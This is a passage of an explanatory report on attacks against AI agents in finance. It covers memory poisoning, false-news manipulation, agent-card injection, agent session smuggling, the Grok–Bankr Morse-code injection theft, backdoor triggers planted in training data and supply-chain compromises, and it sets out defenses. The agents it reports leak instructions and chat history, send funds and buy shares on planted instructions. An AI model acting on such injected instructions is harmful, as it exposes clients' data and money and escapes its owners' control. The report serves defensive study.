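The simulation covered only one month of rising prices, which is too short to predict losses from these attacks. It also left out fees and slippage (the difference between the expected and actual price of a trade), which would have reduced the returns of the agent that made 391 trades. Anyone can publish false news, but to alter a prompt or a positions file, an attacker must first get into the agent's system or trick the agent into making the change.

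### Memories that outlast a session

Many agents save notes to remember a customer's preferences or past trades. A prompt injection in an email usually stops working once the email is no longer in the model's input. But if the agent saves the injected instruction in its notes, the supporting program may put it back into the input days later, when nobody is looking at the original email.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, planted false records in an agent built on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for cryptocurrency agents. ElizaOS kept a single store of past conversations, shared across all users and connected services. Acting as an attacker, the researchers sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord that imitated the format of its own records and included a false history of transfers to the attacker's address. The message ended with a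 harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message.

Later, a different user asked the agent on X to send some cryptocurrency. The program retrieved the false history along with the genuine records, and the agent sent the money to the attacker. The transfer was on a test network, so nobody lost anything. The user's request was legitimate, so a filter that checked only that request would have found nothing wrong.

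Patlan and colleagues then compared planted memories with ordinary injections in simulated cryptocurrency tasks, using four models that are now old. Against the strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ordinary injections almost never succeeded, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Warnings in the prompt also worked much better against ordinary injections. This is probably because the model had been trained to treat web pages and tool results as unreliable but still treated its own history as reliable.

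Further training on examples of planted memories helped more. It cut the attack success rate against a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed more of its tasks under attack. But these were simple one-step tasks, and the training examples contained the same kind of attack as the test.

A firm can make planted memories less dangerous by keeping each client's notes separate and recording who or what supplied every entry. It can also delete old entries and let staff undo everything that came from a bad entry. These controls are not standard. Wang and Saxena found that four of seven published trading systems saved memories without checking them. Recording who supplied an entry does not reveal the original source when an agent summarizes a false article and saves the summary. The entry correctly names the agent as its author, but the article's doubtful origin is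 lost unless the software copies it into the entry.

### Tracing and confirming the news

The simplest protection against false news is a source record, which shows where each item came from and when. A firm can then let its agent trade only on certain sources, such as filings that companies make with a regulator. This would stop the agent from trading on an anonymous post about an arrest, but it could also stop it from acting on the first true report of one, which may not come from an approved source either.

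Source records don't reveal false news when the attacker uses a trusted channel. Wang and Saxena replayed four hoaxes that came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, and they expect that a check of the source label alone would probably have passed all four. In May 2015, a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon even appeared on EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and Avon's shares jumped. A digital signature has the same limitation, because it proves who published a statement but not that the statement is true.

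Corroboration means requiring a second, independent source before acting. For example, the customer's agent might have to find the manufacturer's own announcement before it sells on a news report of a forecast cut. Independence is hard to establish because news sites routinely republish stories from the same wire service, so five sites may be repeating one mistake. If a second outlet copies a false story, the agent can mistake the copy for confirmation and sell. An attacker can also set up several websites and publish a different version of the story on each.

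Software should count the original sources of a story instead of the outlets that carry it. Wang and Saxena propose this as a problem for future research, and neither of their studies tests it on real news feeds. This method would probably work best for events that several sources record independently. If a company cuts its forecast, the cut should appear in a filing as well as in the press, but a takeover rumor may have no second source until the deal is public.

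Zhang and Stadie tested a related defense that divides the news archive into eight parts. The system runs eight times, searching a different part each time, and the final forecast is the median. A single false article can reach only one run, so it has little influence. With one article, 15% of opposing forecasts reversed, close to the rate without any attack. The rate rose to 38% with four versions of the story, each written from a different angle, because they were spread across several parts.

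The researchers also asked the model to judge whether each passage was fabricated before using it. This filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine fresh articles. A model cannot confirm from memory something that happened after its training ended, so it has difficulty telling new facts from fabrications. When the researchers instead changed one fact in a real article, the filter caught only 35% of the altered versions. Those articles were less persuasive than fully invented ones, but the filter did nothing to reduce their effect.

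Combining the two defenses stopped attacks that used four articles, though 16 altered copies still had some effect. The combination discarded 39% of the genuine news, changed 29% of the system's decisions when there was no attack, and needed 48 calls to a model instead of one. It also works only for a firm that controls its own news archive, because it requires dividing the news into eight parts, which an agent that searches the open web cannot do.

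Any form of confirmation takes time. Suppose that selling at once on a true report saves 8% of a position compared with waiting, and selling on a false one costs 3% because the owner has to buy back at a higher price. Selling at once pays on average only if more than 27% of such reports are true (3 ÷ 11). If selling at once saves only 1%, the threshold rises to 75%. A long-term investor can usually wait, while a fund that trades on news within seconds may not be able to. An attacker can lower the share of true reports by publishing more false ones.

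The check has to be able to stop the order. In one of the systems that Zhang and Stadie reconstructed, a supervising model's output flagged the story as single-sourced or missing from other coverage in 29% of attacked runs. But its forecast could replace the average of the other forecasts only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Ordinary software can hold an order until a second source arrives, regardless of the model's confidence.

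### Checking positions with the broker

An agent does not need to keep its own record of what it owns, because the broker already keeps one. If the agent reads its positions from the broker before every order, invented trades in its notes lose most of their effect. It should check open orders as well as completed trades, because otherwise an agent that has ordered 100 shares but not yet received them may order another 100.

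This remedy fails if the attacker controls the connection. In TradeTrap's most destructive attack, the agent checked its holdings each time, but the tampered tool returned the wrong holdings. A safer design has separate software fetch the positions over its own connection to the broker and compare them with the agent's figures. If the agent tries to sell 200 shares and the broker's record shows none, the software rejects the order. It can also compare the agent's prices with a second feed, which would have exposed a $200 quote for Microsoft immediately.

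The broker's record also covers only part of what an agent remembers. It can show that a client owns 200 shares, but not whether the client once asked the agent never to sell them. To verify a remembered request like that, the firm needs the client's original message or a signed instruction. An agent that finds neither should ask the client before it trades.

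## Attacks that pass from one agent to another

False information and hidden instructions can also reach an agent from another agent. For example, a bank's financial assistant might ask an outside research agent for news about a stock. If an attacker runs the research agent or has hijacked it, its reply can mislead the assistant, which may be able to read the client's records and place orders.

### How agents delegate work

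Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is an open standard that lets agents delegate tasks to one another, including agents from different firms. Unlike MCP, which connects an agent to tools and data, A2A connects it to other agents that plan their own work.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes the main steps in delegating a task to another agent. Each agent advertises its abilities in a structured file called an agent card. Suppose a client asks the bank's assistant for a briefing on chip makers. The assistant finds a card that offers market research and sends that agent a task. The two can exchange messages during the work, perhaps to settle which companies to cover. The research agent then returns the briefing.

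The bank cannot see how the research agent produced its output. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes this opacity as A2A's central design principle. The opacity lets companies cooperate without revealing their methods, but it leaves the bank no way to verify what the research agent did with the task.

A trust boundary is the line between the components one party controls and those it does not. The bank's assistant, order tool and client database are on one side, and the outside research agent is on the other. The bank cannot read the research agent's instructions or logs, or shut it down, so it can only judge the messages the agent sends.

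Agent cards cross this boundary before any work begins. According to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), A2A does not require proof of the abilities a card lists, so a malicious agent can claim a skill it lacks to receive sensitive tasks. The card can also carry an injection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a laboratory simulation by the test-equipment company Keysight, in which a host agent copied other agents' cards into its model's input. One card contained hostile instructions. When a customer asked for a hotel room, the model sent the customer's name, travel dates and payment card details to the attacker's server, then delegated the booking as usual. The simulated host agent had tools that could send data to any web address, which a booking agent seldom needs. The article gives no success rate and promotes Keysight's testing product.

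### Why a partner's message carries weight

Developers build teams of agents to act on each other's output, so a request from another agent looks like a normal part of the task. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with instructions to install malware. Seventeen models carried out the instructions at least once when they came from a user, 15 when they were hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed them on. The 18 included a version of Llama 4 that had refused in both other tests.

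These numbers overstate how readily agents obey one another. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts worked. They also made executing its partner's instructions the receiving agent's only job, so part of its obedience came from the design. The models tested date from July 2025 or earlier.

Newer models can be more careful, but their caution depends on how a message reaches them. In the tests reported in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 entirely resisted fabricated claims sent as messages from a fellow agent, but adopted the same claims when they came as the result of a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent had called. A developer who changes how agents are connected could therefore remove a protection without changing the model. Showing the more capable models the original source, or the reasoning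 behind the claim, protected them against a fixed false claim.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that, in a six-agent test system, malicious instructions succeeded less often when sent between agents (31%) than when placed in outside content and tool descriptions (43%). Attacks designed to cascade through the system succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage, because one hijacked agent could make the whole system fail.

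An attack's success also depends a good deal on the model. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested one multi-agent attack on teams built from four models. The attack compromised the team in most runs for two models, in half for another and in none for Claude-4.6. Claude-4.6 agents also warned about the suspicious instructions in 92% of runs. When the other models resisted, they almost always did so silently, which would leave a bank unaware that its agents were under attack.

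### Agent session smuggling

In 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack on a financial assistant that consulted a malicious research assistant through A2A. Unit 42 called the technique agent session smuggling because the malicious agent slips extra messages into a session between the original request and the final answer. Unlike a poisoned document, a malicious agent can read each reply and adapt its next message.

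In one demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for an investment portfolio and then for news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the news request to the research assistant, which responded with a series of harmless-looking questions, as if to clarify the task. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools, the format for calling each tool and the entire chat history. The research assistant then supplied the news.

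The other demonstration led to a trade. The user again asked only for news. The research assistant provided it, along with what it presented as additional processing requirements, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not requested. The attacker needed to know about the purchase tool beforehand, and the tool list from the first demonstration would have revealed it.

Unit 42 saw both attacks because it used a developer's screen that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat interface would probably have shown only the news summary, so the user might have learned of the purchase from the broker's confirmation. Ten shares would be a small loss for most investors, but an attacker could use the same method to make the assistant buy a thinly traded stock that the attacker wanted to sell.

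These were laboratory demonstrations, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in the wild. Unit 42 gave no success rate, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. It also said that the attack does not exploit a flaw in A2A, and any system in which agents hold extended conversations could be exposed. MCP servers are less suited to this attack because they usually handle each request separately and do not run on a language model.

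### The Grok and Bankr theft

The wallet theft described earlier involved real money and two agents from different companies. On May 4, 2026, an attacker took three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from the wallet that Bankr had created for Grok's X account. According to BeInCrypto, Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

Accounts differ on how the wallet got the membership token that widened its permissions. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it as a gift, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives a similar account. CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token already in the wallet. If the token was a gift, a stranger was able to widen the wallet's permissions without its owner's consent.

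The attacker asked Grok to translate the Morse code message. Grok's public reply tagged Bankr's agent and contained a plain-English request to send the DRB to an address the attacker controlled. Decoding a message is an ordinary task for Grok, but Bankr's agent acted on the reply by signing the transfer and sending it to the network. Bankr said in a statement quoted by BeInCrypto that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction". The original post has since disappeared, and CryptoSlate could not check its exact wording.

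An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack. According to 0xDeployer, that rule was lost when Bankr rewrote the agent. The company has since added a stronger block on Grok's account and a setting that lets owners turn off transactions triggered by replies on X.

The attacker quickly moved the tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, to a second wallet and sold them. Bankr said 80% was returned, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 still missing. The reason for the return is disputed. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force calls the incident outright theft and says the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community obtained his personal details.

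A spending limit could have prevented most of the loss. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now describes default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day, and an optional list of approved recipients. At $500 a day, moving $150,000 would take 300 days. It is unclear whether these defaults existed in May or applied to Grok's wallet.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a check on the amount and recipient works regardless of how the attacker persuaded the agent. It can also catch mistakes. In another case, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports described the transfer as an error, and a cap on the amount would have stopped it.

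### How far an attack could spread

Bankr's agent did not pass the attack on to anyone else. In other systems, a hijacked agent might send the attacker's instructions to several agents, each of which could send them to several more. Wang and Saxena estimate the risk with a formula from the study of epidemics:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read a hijacked agent's output, and p is the chance that the output hijacks a given reader and that the reader passes the attack on. R is the average number of agents that each hijacked agent goes on to hijack. The attack eventually dies out if R is below 1, but it can keep growing if R is above 1.

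For p, Wang and Saxena use the success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured for ordinary injections, including 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. With ten readers, R is 10 × 0.107 = 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. At that rate, the number of newly hijacked agents would take about ten rounds to double. The first agent also has a 32% chance (0.893^10) of hijacking no other agents.

The chance that an outbreak never dies out is 1 − q, where q is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

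q = (1 − p + pq)^k

The expression in parentheses is the chance that one reader does not start a lasting chain of hijacks, either because it resists the attack (1 − p) or because it is hijacked but the chain it starts dies out (pq). The outbreak ends only if this is true of all k readers. The table gives the chance that one hijacked agent causes a lasting outbreak.

| Model and value of p | 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers |
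|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% | 57% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |

A firm can therefore lose the benefit of a better model by connecting more agents. If it halves p but doubles the number of readers, R stays the same. The risk is greatest on a shared forum where every agent reads every post, because each new agent adds a reader.

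The values of p are the weakest part of this estimate. Zhao and colleagues counted an injection as successful if it led an agent to send cryptocurrency, even if the agent never repeated the instructions to another agent. Wang and Saxena therefore treat these success rates as upper reference points. If only half of the hijacked agents passed the attack on, R would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54.

But 10.7% is also an average over channels with very different success rates. Only 2% of the email attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, which would give an R of 0.2 with ten readers. Every group-chat attack succeeded, so R could be as high as 10 if each agent repeated the message. A firm needs a value of p for the channel its agents use.

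*Mind Viruses* (2026) counted an agent as infected only if its saved files contained both the planted idea and directions likely to make the agent spread it. In one example, the infection rate was about 16% at the third step of a chain. At that rate, the idea would tend to spread if each agent had contact with more than about six others.

The model also assumes that each reader responds independently of the others, which is doubtful when the agents run on the same language model. Suppose ten identical agents either all follow a message or all reject it, with a 10.7% chance that they follow it. R is still 1.07, but the chance that the first agent hijacks none of them rises from 32% to 89%. In the other 11% of attacks, it hijacks all ten. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading systems, 12 of which used models from the GPT-4 family.

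The formula also assumes that the attack reaches new agents at every step. In a real firm, hijacked agents would soon be sending it to others that were already hijacked. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that R fell below 1 as the supply of uninfected agents shrank, and that total infections grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially. A few agents did most of the spreading, so an average can hide the ones a firm most needs to watch.

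The formula R = k × p leaves out repeated contact and recovery. In a small A2A test, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that one prompt failed in all five trials when sent once but succeeded in three of five when repeated up to 15 times. An infected agent that keeps posting could therefore do more harm than the formula suggests.

Staff can counter this by finding and resetting infected agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) modeled a more infectious attack in which each agent contacts five others per cycle. With 5% of infections cleared per cycle, each infected agent infected the equivalent of 21 to 32 others before recovery. By the same formula, clearing half of infections per cycle would reduce this to 1.6 to 2.4, which is still enough for the attack to spread.

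These uncertainties make the 14% figure a poor forecast for any particular firm. The formula is more useful for comparing designs, since a firm can count an agent's readers even when it cannot measure p well. The formula does not cover harm that spreads through market prices, which can affect agents that nobody has hijacked.

### Defenses between agents

A signed agent card lets the bank confirm that a message came from the research company it hired. Unit 42 recommends signed cards but acknowledges that they don't help if someone hijacks the company's genuine agent, which still has its real name and valid keys.

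In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a medical reimbursement system in which a request passed from a patient's agent to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's. The software signed each message and carried a record of what the patient's agent had authorized. It rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation and reuse of old requests. In the attack it accepted, a genuine partner added permission to approve reimbursements, which succeeded because the software checked who had handled the request but not whether their authority had grown.

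In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent raised the authorized maximum from €120 to €9,000 using only keys it legitimately held. The insurer's agent accepted the change, and every check passed. The agents protected the authorization record with a shared secret key, so a valid authentication code proved that one of them had produced the record but not that the patient's agent had approved the amount.

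Donno and colleagues suggest two remedies, which they did not test. The party that grants authority can sign the limit with a key that nobody else has, and software can reject any later step that tries to increase the limit. The hospital's agent could then ask for €120 or less but not €9,000. It could still submit a false claim for €120. These checks would probably add little delay, since the system's existing checks typically took about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time.

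The bank can also limit the data and tools an outside agent can reach. The bank's assistant can ask for news about chip makers without revealing the client's name, holdings or earlier questions. A separate session with no client records and no order tool could talk to the research agent and return the briefing. In Unit 42's demonstrations, such a session would have had no private chat history to extract and no way to buy the shares. The briefing could still contain a false story or hidden instructions, so the main assistant should treat it as outside text.

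Another defense compares each step with the user's original request. Unit 42 proposes that the assistant record the purpose of a task at the start and end the session if the partner's messages drift away from it, but reported no test of this. A check based on similarity of meaning would probably miss a well-chosen attack, because an instruction to buy a chip maker's shares is closely related to a request for a briefing on chip makers. A fixed rule that a request for news never permits a trade order would be more dependable.

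Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, tested a broader check of whether the sender had the authority for what another agent is about to do with its message. They compared malicious and harmless versions of 975 tasks in systems that used A2A or one of two similar standards. The attacker was always a legitimate participant with ordinary privileges. Without the check, the rate at which attacks achieved their immediate aim was often 90% or higher, but the share of these successes that affected the task's outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%. Later agents sometimes contained the damage. For example, a payment agent may accept a partner's claim that a payment was approved, or it may look for the approval itself and hold the payment if it finds none.

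On finance tasks, the check reduced the attacks' immediate success rate from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share that went on to cause harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. More than half of the attacks still achieved their immediate aim, so the check is not enough to protect large payments. With the check, the agents also completed fewer tasks.

For those, Unit 42 considers human approval through a separate channel the most effective defense. Ordinary software pauses the order and asks the user to confirm it in a push notification or on a fixed screen that no language model can alter. The notification should take the stock, quantity or recipient directly from the pending order, because a hijacked assistant could describe it misleadingly. A user who had asked only for news would probably notice a request to buy 10 shares.

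In Unit 42's other demonstration, the assistant leaked the chat history by answering the research agent's questions. Approval would not have prevented this, because the assistant took no action that would have triggered an approval request. The bank would have had to keep the history out of the session with the research agent.

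## Outside suppliers of models, connectors and data

A bank can refuse to deal with an outside research agent, but it cannot easily do without the companies that supply its own agent's software, computers and data. An attacker who breaks into one of these suppliers may get the bank's records without planting any text for the agent to read. Suppliers also fail without being attacked. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with a failure at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Only about 10% of all incidents were related to cybersecurity.

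### The suppliers behind one answer

Suppose a client asks a bank's assistant whether to sell shares in a chip maker. The bank wrote the assistant's instructions but rents the agent platform, the supporting program around the model. The platform runs on a cloud host's computers and sends the client's question and some account records to a model provider, which may run its model on a different company's cloud. The model outputs a request for the latest price and news, and an MCP server written by yet another company fetches them from a data vendor. The vendor bought the news from a wire service, with which the bank has no contract.

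| Supplier | What a compromise exposes | Whether the bank could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Questions, answers and any client records sent with them; the model's behavior | Rarely, because a leak happens on the provider's machines |
| Cloud host | Potentially every database, key and log stored there | In part: the bank can log its own accounts but not the host's staff or equipment |
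| Agent platform | Tokens for every connected service, and the agent's instructions and history | In part: the connected services log each use of a token, but it looks like normal traffic |
| MCP server | Whatever the agent sends to the tool, and the truth of the replies | Only the replies, unless the bank runs the server itself |
| Data vendor | What the bank looks up, and the accuracy of prices and news | False prices, by comparing a second feed; leaked searches, no |
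| Subcontractors | Whatever the supplier passed on to them | Usually only if the supplier tells the bank |

A data vendor's record of which stocks a fund's agent looked up in the morning may reveal what the fund will buy that afternoon, and an attacker who saw it could trade before the fund does.

The model itself is the hardest part to inspect. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted 250 documents in the training text of several models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). These documents made every model produce gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase. A bank that tested one of these models without knowing the phrase would find nothing wrong. But the effect was harmless and the models were far smaller than those banks use, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant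 a dangerous trigger in a leading model.

### A connector that turns malicious after approval

Firms tend to review a connector only once, before they first use it. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a useful connector and making it malicious after firms have reviewed it.

In September 2025 the security company Koi described a free MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. A developer outside the company had copied Postmark's genuine open-source connector and published the copy on npm, a public library of software packages. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, and a code review would have found nothing suspicious. The next version added one line, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. Software that updated automatically began leaking email without anyone having approved the change.

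The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that 300 organizations were using it, by assuming that a fifth of the downloads were in active use. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers that had already installed it.

A firm that compared the server's tools with its approved list would have missed the change, because the email tool kept its name and inputs. Blocking unfamiliar network addresses wouldn't have helped either, since the copies went out through Postmark with the rest of the mail. Keeping the version the firm had reviewed would have prevented the copying, and checking Postmark's records for recipients the agent had never named would have revealed it.

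A firm can keep a reviewed version of a connector only if it runs the connector on its own machines. Many MCP servers run on the supplier's machines, and the supplier can change the servers at any time. In TradeTrap, a hostile price server changed on a set date. A firm that uses a supplier-run server can only check the server's replies and limit the data it sends there.

An attacker can also take over a legitimate connector through a flaw in its code. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP and had bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed in late November. The firm reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems.

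### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, puts an AI chat agent on a company's website and can copy what visitors say into the company's customer database, which is often hosted by Salesforce. To do this, Drift kept access and refresh tokens for these databases.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that the intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud account and took customers' tokens. From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used those tokens to export large volumes of data from many Salesforce customers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

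ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists the records taken, which included user details, sales prospects and support cases. Support cases are especially useful to a thief because customers asking for help sometimes paste in passwords and keys. The intruder searched the stolen text for AWS keys and for tokens to Snowflake, a data storage service, either of which could have given access to another system. The intruder deleted the query jobs to make the theft harder to notice, but Salesforce's event logs remained, so victims could still work out what was stolen.

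On August 9 the intruder also went beyond Salesforce, using other Drift tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft canceled the tokens they controlled, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store.

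Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). Many of those that came forward are security vendors, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Tenable. Workiva, which sells companies software for preparing their financial reports, also came forward. Banks appeared much less often among the confirmed victims, but many buy from these companies, and a support case at a security vendor may describe a bank's own defenses.

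Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare of the theft about a week after the intruder's last visit. Cloudflare then found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift but lost nothing. The intruder had a valid Drift token, but Okta's Salesforce database accepted that token only from approved network addresses.

The attack on Drift, an AI agent, did not require hijacking its model, so training the model to resist hidden instructions or filtering what it read would have made no difference.

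JPMorgan's security chief, Patrick Opet, had warned of nearly the same attack four months earlier, in an open letter to the bank's suppliers. His example was an AI calendar service that holds a token for the company's email. A thief who compromised the service would get direct access to confidential messages. Opet wrote that several of the bank's suppliers had suffered incidents in the previous three years, and that the bank had to cut some of them off while it dealt with the threat. He asked suppliers to put security ahead of new features and to stop relying on tokens that are easy to steal and reuse.

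### Malicious code in a shared package

Developers build agents largely from free packages, each of which may depend on dozens more. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code inside every firm that installs it.

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. They first tampered with Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their code, and used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24 they released two malicious versions. Any computer that installed one of them ran code that collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. In one version the code ran whenever any Python program started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Administrators of the public Python library blocked both versions within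 hours.

LiteLLM is an attractive target because a computer that runs it often stores keys for several model providers. The attackers got in through the scanner that its developers were sensibly using to check their code.

On August 30, 2025, Wealthsimple, a Canadian online broker, detected an earlier attack of this kind. It traced the intrusion to a compromised software package, which it did not name, written by a trusted third party. The company said the intruder had seen personal data belonging to less than 1% of its clients, including account numbers and social insurance numbers, but had taken no money or passwords. Wealthsimple had about three million clients, so nearly 30,000 could have been affected.

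A firm can protect itself by recording the exact version and hash of every package and refusing anything that doesn't match. It can also wait a few days before installing routine updates, since other users often discover malicious versions within hours. Waiting is risky when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, so the firm needs a faster route for urgent fixes.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

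Model providers also buy ordinary business software, which can expose them. Fortune (2026) reported that drafts of Anthropic's web pages were open to the public in March 2026 because of what the company called human error in setting up an outside publishing tool. In October, the startup Cathedral got considerably further.

Cathedral, a cybersecurity company, tried to break into Anthropic's systems through a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to get in through flaws in third-party business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

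Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held basic user account records and contact details for some customers and partners. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, reports that Cathedral did not reach customers' messages, the models' answers, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the vulnerabilities. There was no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

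The two companies disagree mainly about how much this matters. In its report, Cathedral presents it as a warning to every American company, because weaknesses in common software had exposed one of the most advanced. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and had broken the program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each company had something to gain from its version. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic handled outside software.

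For a bank that uses Claude, the most important fact is that the intruders did not reach the conversations, which could contain client records. A criminal with a list of customer contacts could still pose as Anthropic and ask a bank's engineers for their keys. The bank has to take most of this on trust, because the evidence of what Cathedral opened is in Anthropic's logs.

### Many firms, few providers

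The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about AI in 2024. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The three most common cloud hosts made up 73% of the cloud hosts named. These are shares of mentions, not of money or transactions, and the survey predates most of the agents now in use. Better figures are scarce, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI.

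When many firms share a provider, a single failure can disrupt all of them at once. An outage in October 2025 affected numerous UK financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage hit several European firms for hours, and in November a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks.

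A government can also cut off access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for any foreign national, inside or outside the country, and the company disabled access that day. The government was apparently concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the problem too narrow to justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations between Amazon's chief executive and US officials had prompted the order. According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. A bank in Frankfurt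 whose agents ran only on Fable 5 could have lost the use of them by the weekend through no fault of its own.

Using few suppliers has advantages. A large cloud host can spend far more on security than the hypothetical wealth manager with 4,000 clients, and it can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. A firm that moved to a small, obscure provider would be less likely to fail at the same time as everyone else, but might well be more likely to fail overall.

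### What a firm can require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to include certain terms in their technology contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists audit and inspection rights, incident notice, recovery plans, the return or deletion of data, the right to end the contract, and terms on subcontractors. A supplier that supports a critical function must also take part in tests that imitate real attackers. In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors issued a statement on how they expect firms to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. It adds no legal duties for model providers, but they can expect harder questions from customers.

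Each of these rights is narrower than it sounds. A large provider will usually offer an independent auditor's report instead of a visit. That report covers the controls the auditor examined over some past period, and may include little about a forgotten GitHub account. If a supplier promises to tell customers about an incident within 24 hours, the 24 hours start only when the supplier notices something. The Drift thefts began on August 8, and Salesloft and Salesforce did not cancel the tokens until August 20.

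Limits on data retention are worth more, because thieves cannot steal data the supplier has deleted. Under zero data retention, a model provider doesn't store a customer's questions or the model's answers after processing them. Providers have resisted this partly because they search stored conversations for misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a service that combines zero retention with automated monitoring, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). A bank that chooses zero retention has to keep its own logs, or it will have nothing to examine after an attack. An intruder inside the provider's systems could still copy the data while the provider handles a request.

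Version pinning means staying on one named version until the firm decides to change. The firm can verify a package's version by its hash, but it never receives the file for a hosted model, so it can only ask for a dated version and trust the provider to supply it. It can run the same few hundred test questions every day and investigate if the answers shift, though this test would miss a trigger phrase like the one in the poisoning experiment. Providers also retire old models. Anthropic commits to giving at least 60 days' notice, but the June order left no time for that.

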